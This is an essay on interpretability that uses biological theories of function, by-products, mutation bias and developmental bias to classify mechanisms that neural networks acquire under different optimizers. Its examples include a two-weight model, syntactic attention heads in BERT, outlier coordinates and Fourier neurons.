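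In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. In *The Traditional Selected Effects Theory*, Garson uses zebra stripes, which are thought to deter biting flies, to discuss how an effect can explain a trait that seems to come before it. The solution is that stripes deterred flies from earlier zebras, those zebras left more offspring, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

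Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* defends a similar historical definition from her 1984 book. Other philosophers define function by what a trait contributes now, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* explains. The two definitions can give different results, because a trait can arise for another reason and become useful later, or remain after it stops being useful.

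The historical account needs a way to tell which effect caused the selection. Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles, which he revisits in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008). The toy has a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and the square ones have other colours, so only red marbles get through. There is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* roundness, because a green round marble would have passed and a red square one would not.

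In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. A trait is an adaptation for a task if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it performed that task. Sober was answering Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that a mindless process can't select for only one of two traits that always occur together. He replies that "selection for" describes a cause, and one trait can cause reproductive success while the trait that accompanies it does not. Hearts, for example, both pump blood and make noise. Animals would do fine if we muffled their hearts without stopping them, but they would die if we kept the noise and stopped the pumping.

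### By-products

Gould and Lewontin (1979) argue in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that biologists often skip this kind of check. Their example is the spandrels of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that form where arches meet under a round dome. The spaces came with the arches, and artists then filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures.

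Some of Gould and Lewontin's biological examples have the same structure. Many clams grow a zigzag pattern that nobody can see, because the animals live buried or under an opaque coating. In one species, translucent triangles in the pattern let light through to algae that live inside the shell. This use doesn't explain why clams in general have the pattern. Other by-products arise because traits share a cause. They cite a calculation by Russell Lande which implies that breeding mice for body size alone also enlarges their brains, by about 27% for each doubling of body size.

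They also describe a case that is closer to networks with equal loss. *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts usually have thick, white, squat shells. Twelve combinations of growth patterns can produce this shape, and all twelve occur in the Bahamas. The shape is an adaptation, but selection may not explain why the combination differs from one island to the next.

A by-product doesn't have to be inevitable, although the spandrel metaphor suggests a trait that could not have been otherwise. Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, argues that few if any biological traits truly lack alternatives. The "trait delimitation" in his title refers to how biologists divide organisms into traits, and the two-weight model shows why that division matters. Every solution outputs 10 for the input (2, 4), so this output has no alternative, but it's hardly a separate trait, because a linear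 model that outputs 5 for (1, 2) must output 10 for twice that input. The prediction for (1, 0) is separate, and it can be 1, 5/3, 0 or any other number. Calling something a by-product therefore doesn't explain why it took one form rather than another.

### Selection with only one network

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Gradient descent instead updates a single network, which neither reproduces nor competes with other networks. The closest analogue to selection is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different. Each step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, which is the closest analogue to inheritance.

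Even so, the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" applies here. In the two-weight model, the first weight equals both its contribution to the training output and the model's prediction for (1, 0), so these two effects always have the same size, like pumping and noise that always occur together. The loss selects for the contribution, and the prediction is a by-product. Training would proceed exactly as before if someone overrode the prediction, but the first weight would never move if someone blocked the contribution.

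We can even calculate how far it comes along. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of (1, 2), so

$$\frac{\text{change in output for }(1,0)}{\text{change in output for }(1,2)} = \frac{(1,0)\cdot(1,2)}{(1,2)\cdot(1,2)} = \frac15$$

As the training output rises from 0 to 5, the prediction rises from 0 to 1, much as mouse brains grow when breeders select for body size. With sign descent, the ratio is 1/3, so the prediction ends at 5/3. The update rule thus influences which by-products appear, which biologists would compare to mutation bias or developmental bias.

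Taken literally, the historical definitions of function don't cover any of this. Millikan's definition, which Buller quotes, requires reproduction from ancestors with similar traits, and Neander's refers to the ancestors' fitness and genotype. These definitions come close to covering the bred network that draws the Picbreeder skull, because it had ancestors and siblings, but not the copy that Kumar and colleagues trained with SGD.

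Garson has proposed a broader version, in which a trait can also acquire a function by being retained while others are lost. This version doesn't require reproduction, but it still requires a population. One could treat the neurons in a layer as the population. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained on modular addition, for instance, weight decay shrank some neurons to almost nothing while others stayed large. But a single mechanism usually spreads over many neurons, so treating neurons as the population covers only part of what we want to explain.

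Wright's simpler idea does survive, since a mechanism can be present because of what it does. One might object that the gradient depends on what a slightly stronger mechanism *would* do, whereas natural selection rewards what a trait *has done*. But consider a mode in matrix factorization, which grows at the rate $2w(\sigma-w)$. Its past success matters only through the strength $w$ it has already reached. The standard equation for the spread of a favourable gene has the same form,

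$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the gene's share of the population and $s$ its advantage. There too, past success matters only through the share the gene has already reached. The objection would therefore count against ordinary adaptations as well.

It seems reasonable to call a mechanism an adaptation to the training objective if it grew because strengthening it lowered the loss. This definition keeps the explanatory part of the historical account and drops the part about ancestry. The parallel with biological adaptation is weaker in a single layer. In the two-weight model, the first weight starts growing from zero, before it has contributed anything.

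### Three tests

Researchers can ask three things about a mechanism they find in a network. The comparison test asks whether the loss is lower with this mechanism than with an alternative. The growth test asks whether the mechanism grew because of its contribution to lowering the loss. The removal test asks whether the loss rises if the mechanism is taken out now. It's tempting to treat these as three ways of measuring one thing, but they can disagree even with two weights:

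| Trait | Does the loss favour it over the alternative? | Did its contribution make it grow? | Does removing it raise the loss now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight of 1 rather than 5/3, after gradient descent from zero | no | yes | yes |
| The same weight, after the first input has become zero in all the data | no | yes | no |
| Weights of (1, 2) rather than (0, 0), because the random start happened to land there | yes | no | yes |
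| Leftover of the start (2, −1) in the solution (3, 1) | no | no | depends on how |

In the first row, setting the first weight to zero lowers the output from 5 to 4 and raises the loss to 0.5, so the weight is useful. It also grew because it was useful, but its usefulness doesn't explain its exact value, since (5/3, 5/3) fits equally well. The *Cerion* shells are similar.

The second row is a vestige. Suppose the training data switch to the single input (0, 1) with the answer 2. The model already fits this, and the first weight no longer affects the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at 1 forever. Weight decay would gradually shrink it toward zero. Some theorists of function distinguish the spread of a trait from its maintenance. The same distinction matters in training with weight decay, because a mechanism has to keep lowering the loss to persist.

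The third row is luck. The weights fit the data perfectly, and no selection produced them.

In the last row, the solution (3, 1) is the sum of (1, 2), which training added, and (2, −1), which was left over from initialization. The leftover adds 2 to the training output through the first weight and subtracts 2 through the second. Removing the whole leftover keeps the loss at zero, but removing only the part in the first weight lowers the output to 3 and raises the loss to 2. Someone who tested the first weight alone would conclude that all of that weight was needed, although two thirds of it only cancels the leftover in the second weight.

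On the historical account, the growth test determines whether a mechanism is an adaptation. It's also the hardest test to carry out, because it requires records from training. The removal test requires only the finished network, which is probably why interpretability researchers use it so much.

### Saphra's case for watching training

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues against methods that look only at a network's final state, which she calls by the article's title. Without the training history, she argues, it's hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. A structure might be a side effect of training, or it might have mattered early and then become vestigial, like the human tailbone.

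Removing a structure doesn't settle whether it is adaptive. Saphra points out in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that a vestigial structure can become entangled with parts of the network that produce noise and then cancel it, so removing the structure breaks the network. The last row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A removal test at the end of training can also miss a structure that the network needed earlier to reach its final solution, as webbing might evolve for gliding before an animal has wings.

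Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes experiments in which preventing these neurons from forming improved performance, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. A follow-up study found that networks need them only briefly, early in training.

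The egg in her title belongs to the prinia, an African bird whose eggs carry elaborate markings that differ from bird to bird. The markings work as signatures that help the bird recognize eggs a cuckoo finch has slipped into its nest, though scientists first assumed they were camouflage. Some of the best evidence comes from nesting birds that spread to islands without such parasites, where their descendants' eggs gradually lost their markings. Scientists could not have told the two explanations apart by observing only the finished egg.

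Saphra doesn't claim that studying a network's training history is always necessary. Researchers can establish what a neuron responds to from the finished network alone. She also says that observing training isn't enough, because causal claims need interventions. Her argument is strongest when the question is why a mechanism exists. Researchers who only want to know what happens without a neuron can delete it and see, though they should be careful about what they conclude from the result.

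### Syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a well-known structure in BERT, an older language model trained to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. When the model has to fill in the verb in "the bird builds nests", one head attends mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Earlier work had shown that such heads exist and that removing them does more damage than removing other heads. The heads therefore pass the removal test, but they could still be an entangled vestige.

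Chen and colleagues measured how often the best head for each type of relation pointed to the grammatically correct word. They compared this with performance on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a correct sentence such as "These patients do respect themselves" to an incorrect one ending in "himself". Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the amount of syntactic attention had no significant correlation with either the loss or the BLiMP score. The paper reports $R^2$ values of −2,821 and −317, which an ordinary regression line fitted to the same data can't produce, so we can infer little from them about the size of any relationship. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Still, if more syntactic attention reliably went with better grammar, some sign of it should have appeared.

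The history of training looked quite different. Around step 20,000, syntactic attention rose abruptly while the loss fell steeply. The BLiMP score began to jump right afterwards. To test whether one caused the other, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\gamma$ measures the attention between two grammatically connected words and the sum runs over all such pairs. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps, with the loss measured on hidden words only.

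| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made the models worse at grammar and at filling in missing words. This is consistent with the lack of correlation, because all 25 ordinary models had developed the structure, and small differences in its amount may not matter once there is enough of it. When Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention, the grammar score began to jump before the attention had levelled off, which also suggests a threshold.

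The result of the comparison test therefore depends on the alternative. Ordinary syntactic attention gives a lower loss than suppressed attention, but increasing it doesn't lower the loss further. Learning it as early as possible isn't best either, since suppressing it for 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the delay gave the models time to learn to use more distant words, a strategy that otherwise competes with syntactic attention. The benefit was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted too long, the abrupt rise never came, even after the penalty was removed.

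The suppressed models still scored 67%, well above chance, so syntactic attention isn't the only way models can learn grammar. Grammatically connected words are often close together, so the penalty may also have interfered with other ways the models use nearby words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results might reflect a closely related structure. A useful control would penalize attention between unconnected words at the same distances.

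The experiment makes it likely that syntactic attention helps a network learn grammar. It is less certain that the attention developed for that reason, because the gradient depends on how well the network predicts hidden words, and learning grammar is only one way to improve those predictions. Saphra's essay in The Gradient mentions the phrase "football match", whose two words are grammatically connected but also often occur together. An attention head that links them could lower the loss through co-occurrence alone. In ordinary text, the benefits of tracking grammar and of tracking co-occurrence nearly always appear together.

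One could test whether grammar alone selects for the specialized heads by training a model on text in which every noun is replaced by a random noun of the same number, and every verb by a random verb of the same form. The grammar would stay intact, but nouns and verbs would no longer tend to occur with particular words. If the heads still appeared at the usual point in training, grammar alone would be enough to select for them. If they didn't, their growth in ordinary training probably depends on which words tend to occur together, and at least part of their grammatical ability would be a by-product.

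## Where do mechanisms chosen by the optimizer belong?

Networks with syntactic attention have a lower loss than networks without it, so an adaptive explanation can appeal to that difference. The two-weight model gains no such advantage by predicting 1 rather than 5/3 for the input (1, 0), because both solutions fit the training example exactly. Gradient descent from zero always reaches the solution that predicts 1, and sign descent reaches the one that predicts 5/3. How should we classify a trait that an optimizer reliably produces even though the loss would be just as low without it?

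A mechanism chosen by the optimizer could still be an adaptation, if the optimizer in effect lowers something other than the plain loss. It could also be incidental, or it could belong to a third category, for traits with a consistent direction that doesn't come from differences in loss.

Nobody seems to have asked this question directly about optimizers, though several authors come close. In an essay in The Gradient, Saphra compares some side effects of training to junk DNA, but doesn't consider whether side effects that always go in the same direction belong in a separate category. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes natural selection and optimizers with one equation, but it classifies the parts of an update, not the traits that result. Applying the biologists' categories to optimizers therefore appears to be new,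 and the three answers below are reconstructions that no one has yet defended or attacked in print.

### A modified objective

The adaptive answer uses the earlier definition, in which a mechanism is an adaptation to an objective if it grew because strengthening it lowered that objective. The added premise is that an optimizer that tends to reach some zero-loss solutions rather than others is lowering a modified objective, the loss plus some other quantity. A mechanism that grew because strengthening it lowered this sum is therefore an adaptation to the sum.

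The added premise is true for an L2 penalty, because a developer wrote the additional quantity into the objective. It is approximately true for random label noise, which makes the weights drift as if the loss included a penalty on curvature.

Gradient descent without weight decay reaches the shortest solution, (1, 2), when it starts from zero, but nothing in the process responds to the length of the weight vector. We can test this by moving the trained weights along the line of solutions to (3, 1) and continuing to train. With a small L2 penalty, the weights return almost to (1, 2). Without one, they stay at (3, 1).

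The same push would have different results in other cases. If someone altered the unknown entries of a low-rank matrix learned from a few known entries, further training would not restore its low rank, because the loss and gradient would still be zero. A linear classifier would slowly recover its margin, and label noise would bring a sharp solution back to a flat one.

Some preferences fit no modified objective at all. Suppose a rule gives the first of the two weights twice the step size of the second. Starting from zero, both weights then rise at the same speed and reach (5/3, 5/3). If this were ordinary gradient descent on some function $F$, the slopes of $F$ would have to be

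$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_1} = 2r, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_2} = 2r, \qquad r = w_1+2w_2-5$$

The slope along $w_1$ would change by 4 per unit of $w_2$, and the slope along $w_2$ by 2 per unit of $w_1$. These two rates must be equal for any smooth function, so no such $F$ exists. The rule lowers the original loss using a different measure of distance. Adam's rescaling is of this type, but its step sizes also change during training.

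Among the exact solutions, the end point (5/3, 5/3) minimizes $w_1^2/2 + w_2^2$, but only when training starts at zero, so this function fails the push test, as the Euclidean length did. For a single ReLU neuron, Vardi reported a proof that even the end point cannot be summarized this way. Pascanu and colleagues cite an experiment by Fort and colleagues in which an explicit penalty that ignored the gradients could not easily replace the optimizer's regularizing effect. This is weaker evidence, since a better penalty might have worked.

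The opposite worry is that a modified objective is too easy to find, because for any solution training reaches, one can define a penalty that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Gould and Lewontin complain about the same freedom in biology. They cite a study in which David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates. They attacked much less when he repeated the test after laying. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery when it matters most. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males might have recognized the dummy from the first test, and that Barash could have checked this by showing it to a male for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the study with a related species and didn't find the same behaviour, they proposed a different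 adaptive story for each species.

A modified objective avoids this complaint if it follows from the update rule and then predicts training runs that weren't used to derive it. The central flow, which lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$, meets this standard because its predictions held up in real training runs. A network's limited sharpness can therefore reasonably count as an adaptation to that constrained problem.

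### Do people select optimizers for their mechanisms?

An adaptive explanation could also come from outside the training run. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that the field's algorithms form an evolving population. Published methods vary, later papers inherit features from earlier ones, and some features spread at the expense of others, as ReLU units did at the expense of an older type. They compare training to an organism's development, because it turns the description of an algorithm into a finished model. On this view, networks might have low-rank solutions because developers kept the training methods whose networks did well. They call their account qualitative and say that nobody yet knows what corresponds to genes.

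But selecting an optimizer doesn't mean selecting it for everything it does. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the noise hearts make is a side effect. Similarly, if developers keep Muon because it is fast, its effects on the mechanisms networks learn are side effects. Pascanu and colleagues complain that speed is the usual criterion for choosing optimizers.

A similar dispute appears under the forum post *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*, which argues that evolution organizes genomes so that common mutations produce useful changes. A commenter replied that gene variants with this effect usually spread because they are beneficial in themselves, and the author agreed that selection rarely, if ever, favors future flexibility over present fitness.

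Developers also compare models on test data, and test scores depend on which solution training finds. Developers can therefore select for a mechanism, but only if it changes something they measure. In Kaul and colleagues' experiments, outlier coordinates didn't noticeably affect perplexity, so developers comparing perplexities would have no reason to avoid them. But the outliers did ruin 4-bit storage. A developer who switched to OrthoAdam for that reason would be selecting for networks without outliers, and the absence of outliers would then have an adaptive explanation.

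### No cost, no adaptation

The view that these mechanisms are incidental requires fewer assumptions. Training selects only on the loss, so if replacing the optimizer changes the mechanism but not the loss, the mechanism's contribution to lowering the loss can't explain why the network has it instead of the alternative. The best support comes from Kaul and colleagues' largest model, where OrthoAdam and a modified softmax removed the outliers without increasing perplexity.

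An example from biology shows that many different mechanisms can perform a task equally well. *From the possible to the optimal*, a 2026 paper, used gradient descent to design gene networks that pattern embryos. A continuum of networks produced exactly the same pattern of four equal domains. In some settings, however, gradient descent found only a few of the possible designs. The study did not separate the biases of gradient descent from the structure of the solution space. Doing so would have required another search method that could produce thousands of networks.

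Chance by-products vary from run to run, but other by-products recur, so a mechanism that gradient descent consistently favors could still be a by-product. *Phenotypic spandrel* (2015) considers how immune cells recognize a molecule by how long it binds, regardless of how many copies are present. Biochemical networks evolved in simulations to do this systematically showed antagonism, in which one type of molecule weakens the response to another. Antagonism follows mathematically from the computation the cell has to perform, even though it was not selected for.

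Repetition is therefore compatible with the incidental answer, but it does show that more than chance is at work. Changing the seed and the optimizer separately can help identify the cause. A trait that varies with the seed is at least partly due to chance. One that persists through every change of seed and optimizer, as antagonism presumably would, probably follows from the task or the architecture. One that persists across seeds but disappears with a different optimizer is due to the update rule.

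A more serious problem is that "incidental" covers too much. It applies to anything present for a reason other than lowering the loss, which includes everything in the proposed third category as well as rounding errors and leftovers of the random initialization. Anyone proposing a third category has to show that its members differ from other incidental features in a way that matters. Biologists have argued over a similar distinction for decades.

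### Mutation bias

When evolution has to wait for new variants to arise, the order in which they arise matters, so a tendency to produce one kind of mutation more often can affect the direction of evolution. The traditional view is that selection determines the direction and mutation only supplies raw material. The argument for this view is that mutations are rare, so a bias in which ones occur should be too weak to matter against selection. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001) showed in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* that this argument assumes the relevant variants are already present in the population.

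*Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) explains this with a blind robot that climbs a mountain. The robot reaches out to a nearby hold and then either commits to it or doesn't. If it commits more readily to higher holds, it climbs. If it also reaches out more often on its left, it climbs up and to the left, and on rough ground it ends on a different peak.

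In the corresponding model, two beneficial mutations compete. They arise at rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ and have selective advantages $s_1$ and $s_2$. When mutations are rare, each one usually spreads or disappears before the next appears, and the odds that the population ends up with the second are

$$\frac{P_2}{P_1} = \frac{u_2}{u_1}\times\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

Suppose the first mutation has an advantage of 2% and the second only 1%, but the second arises ten times as often. The odds in favor of the second are then $10\times\tfrac12 = 5$, so it wins five times out of six despite being less beneficial. Stoltzfus's simulations matched the formula in populations of 100 and 1,000, and mutation bias still affected the outcome in larger ones. Making selection up to 200 times stronger, with the ratio of the advantages fixed, didn't change the odds. Mutation and selection don't oppose each other here, because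 mutation determines which variants arise and selection determines which of them stay.

The effect vanishes when both mutations are already present. Even at starting frequencies of 0.5%, the fitter one nearly always won, however strong the mutation bias was. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* adds that this only partly rules out a role for mutation, since mutation also influenced which variants were present.

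Experiments support the idea. In one that Stoltzfus describes, a virus adapted in the presence of a chemical that favours a particular kind of mutation. Changes that cut a protein short evolved eleven times, and all eleven were of the favoured kind. Other researchers have altered the mutation bias, which is the closest biological counterpart to swapping the optimizer. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* reports that reversing the usual mutation bias of the bacterium *E. coli* raised the share of beneficial mutations by a factor of about 2.5 to 12. That experiment measured the supply of beneficial mutations, not what eventually evolved.

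In evolution, the closest parallel to mechanisms with equal loss is mutations with equal advantages, where the odds of each one prevailing depend only on the mutation rates. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* calls the importance of biases in mutation rates obvious when several genetic routes lead to an adaptive trait with similar fitness.

Even then, the winning mutation spreads by selection. Selection explains why the population changed at all, while mutation bias explains why it acquired that mutation rather than the other. Likewise, the first weight in the two-weight model grew because growing lowered the loss, and it stopped at 1 rather than 5/3 because of the update rule.

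### Developmental bias

Selection acts on bodies, and development determines which changes in bodies the available mutations can produce. In a classic 1985 paper, John Maynard Smith and colleagues gathered many examples of this, which they called developmental constraints, a term that covered biases as well as limits. Critics complained that such accounts only restated that variation is biased, without explaining why selection wouldn't override the bias. *A new evolutionary cause, and some implications*, on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis website, presents Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's model as the missing explanation, because variants that development produces often also tend to arrive first.

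Some later models include development. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes simulations by Schaper and Louis in which populations of RNA molecules could reach either of two fitter shapes. The shape that more sequences produce could take over even when the other, rarer shape was fitter, an effect they called the arrival of the frequent. The same review cites a model of leaf development in which a bias towards simple leaves could explain evolutionary trends without any selection.

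Isaac Salazar-Ciudad has objected to the word "bias" because it suggests that all imaginable forms should have been equally likely, whereas development simply produces the forms it does. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* replies that uniformly random mutations provide a clear baseline, and that the forms they produce are not uniformly distributed.

The objection is harder to answer for optimizers, because every optimizer favours some solutions over others. One could use a random draw from all the weights that fit as a baseline. In the two-weight model, this draw favours no particular prediction for (1, 0), so an optimizer whose solution always predicts 1 is strongly directed by comparison. But the baseline depends on the range of weights one draws from and how one measures volume in weight space, and there is no obviously correct choice for either. The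 weaker claim that gradient descent and sign descent have different directions doesn't need a baseline.

### Robustness among equals

Mutation bias concerns the supply of variants, but another precedent concerns variants that are all present and equally fit. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen considered a network of genotypes with the same high fitness, in which two genotypes are linked if a single mutation turns one into the other. All genotypes outside the network have much lower fitness.

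Suppose a network has four genotypes, with one linked to each of the other three and no other links. In a large population, the central genotype ends up with 37% of the population and the others with 21% each, whereas an even spread would give each 25%. The central genotype has a larger share because its mutations are more likely to produce another fit genotype, so its descendants survive more often. In general, the shares are proportional to the entries of the leading eigenvector of the matrix that records the links.

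van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on 51,028 RNA sequences that fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which an average of 12.0 preserve the shape. The theory predicted an average of 15.7 for an evolving population, and simulated populations approached that value.

The effect occurs only in a population that holds many genotypes at once. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, nearly all individuals share one genotype at any time, and the population visits every genotype in the network equally often without becoming more robust. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the theory to experiments on an enzyme and estimated that about 51% of single mutations would be harmless in a large evolving population, more than the average over the network.

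In 2001, Wilke and colleagues showed with self-copying computer programs that, at high mutation rates, programs that copied themselves more slowly but tolerated mutations better could displace faster ones. This became known as the survival of the flattest. For instance, a program that makes ten copies, of which 40% still work, leaves four working descendants on average, while one that makes six copies, of which 80% work, leaves 4.8.

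These results are a poor precedent for a category without differences in success. The genotypes are equally fit as individuals, but the robust ones leave more surviving descendants, so selection favours them over several generations. Flat solutions have a similar advantage in noisy training. In the $uv$ model, (3, 0.33) and (1, 1) have the same loss without noise, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both weights raises the average loss to about 0.046 around (3, 0.33) and only 0.010 around (1, 1).

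The cause is different, however. A population of identical individuals would show no preference for flat solutions. Gradient descent trains a single network, which drifts towards flat solutions because the gradient beside the valley floor points partly along the valley.

### One update instead of two steps

The main difference between these precedents and training is that the precedents produce a change in two steps. Stoltzfus's robot reaches for a hold, then accepts or refuses it. *Constructive neutral evolution* likewise describes evolution as introducing variants and then sorting them, and either step can be biased. Gradient descent never refuses a variant, because a single calculation from the slope of the loss determines both what could change and what does.

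A two-step version of the two-weight model shows why this matters. Suppose a hill-climbing optimizer starts at (0, 0), tries tiny changes to one weight at a time, and keeps only those that lower the loss.

| How often it tries each weight | How it accepts improvements | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | In proportion to their size | (1, 2) |
| The first weight twice as often | In proportion to their size | (5/3, 5/3) |
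| Equally often | All of them | (5/3, 5/3) |

On average, the first climber behaves like gradient descent and like natural selection with rare mutations, where a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its advantage. The other two climbers both end where sign descent does, one because of a bias in which changes it tries and the other because of which changes it accepts. The question of which step contains the bias has no answer for sign descent itself, so its preference can't literally be a mutation bias.

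Frank's equation gives a better way to compare the two processes. He writes every update as

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights or traits, $f$ is the direction in which performance improves, $M$ rescales that direction, $b$ is a further systematic change and $\xi$ is noise. In natural selection, $M$ records how much the traits vary and how they vary together. In gradient descent it is a constant step size, and in Adam it holds a separate step size for each weight. If breeders select on two uncorrelated traits and one varies twice as much as the other, that trait responds twice as strongly to the same selection. The rule that gave the first weight twice the step size did the same thing.

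Frank classifies weight decay as a bias independent of performance, so it belongs to $b$. This explains the result of the push test. Once the loss is zero everywhere nearby, $f$ is zero and $M$ has nothing to rescale, so a displaced solution stays where it is unless weight decay, which still acts, brings it back. A preference that comes from $M$ therefore affects the solution only while the loss is still falling, whereas mutations keep occurring whether or not they are useful.

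Frank describes the equation as a way of dividing up change rather than an empirical hypothesis. The division can depend on the time scale. At the edge of stability, for example, each step of gradient descent is just $Mf$, and the pressure towards lower sharpness appears as a separate term only after averaging over many steps.

Training also differs from evolution in what it changes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) notes that deep learning sets the individual weights directly, while evolution selects DNA, which produces a brain only indirectly. This difference weakens the comparison with developmental bias, unless we treat training itself as development, as Kaznatcheev and Kording do.

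*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) suggests another reading, in which the random initial weights are a pool of variants and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. Nothing renews the pool after initialization. This resembles evolution from variants that are already present, where mutation bias had no effect. The reading fits the growth of modes from small initial values quite well, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent and Muon amplify the same pool differently.

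### Sorting the cases

The table applies these distinctions to the main cases. "Seeds" means repeated training runs with new random initial weights and data orders. An asterisk marks entries that are contested or weakly supported.

| Trait | Does the loss distinguish it? | Does it repeat across seeds? | Does it track something that affects performance? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean margin (gradient descent) | Only among classifiers of equal Euclidean norm | Yes, in linear classifiers | Sometimes* | Adaptation, relative to a norm* |
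| Max-norm margin (Adam) | Only among classifiers of equal max-norm | Yes, with full batches and negligible ε | Depends on the data* | Adaptation, relative to a norm* |
| Low rank (small start) | No, among exact fits | Yes, if the start is small enough | Yes, if the task has a simple shared structure* | Third category |
| Outlier coordinates (Adam) | No | Their presence does, their positions may not* | Compression, but hardly perplexity | Third category* |
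| Small weights (L2 penalty) | Only with the penalty included | Yes | Often, as in grokking* | Adaptation to the penalized loss |
| Balanced factors | No | Yes, with a small start or decay | Tolerance to errors in the weights, but not outputs | Depends on the cause |
| Fourier neurons | Depends on the loss and penalty* | The algorithm does, the frequencies may not* | Yes, accuracy on new sums | Adaptation* |

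The margins are difficult to place because a wider margin gives a lower loss only among weights of equal size, and in training the optimizer determines which norm measures size. One could call the wide margin an adaptation and put the choice of norm in the third category, the same division as for the first weight. Whether the choice helps depends on the data. When Dragutinović and Ranganath gave networks a misleading feature, no optimizer was best in every case.

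Low rank also has two parts to explain, the learned modes and the missing ones. The learned modes grew because they lowered the loss, so each is an adaptation in the growth sense. The optimizer explains why the other modes are missing. They would have fitted the known entries too, but the strong modes removed the error before the weak ones had grown. Usefulness for predicting the unknown entries can't explain why the weak modes are missing, because those entries had no effect on training.

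Balanced factors show that the same trait can belong in different categories depending on how it arose. If two factors start out tiny and the steps are very small, they end up nearly balanced only because they began that way, so the balance is inherited from the start and incidental in the ordinary sense. With an L2 penalty, they become balanced because balance lowers the penalty, so the balance is an adaptation to the penalized loss. With label noise, noisy gradients push them toward balance, even though the noise-free loss is equally low at every solution. Someone examining only the final weights could not tell these histories apart.

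The evidence that an optimizer's axes can cause a mechanism is strongest for outlier coordinates, but we have less evidence about what they do than for any of the other mechanisms. If later layers had come to rely on an outlier's constant value, removing it would raise the loss. The outlier would still be a by-product that acquired a use, like the translucent triangles in the clam shells, rather than an adaptation.

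How we classify Fourier neurons depends on which theory of their origin is right. If they grow first because they correlate best with the remaining error, they are adaptations to the plain loss, even though a lookup table would eventually fit the same sums equally well. If weight decay gradually replaces a memorized solution with them, they are adaptations to the penalized loss.
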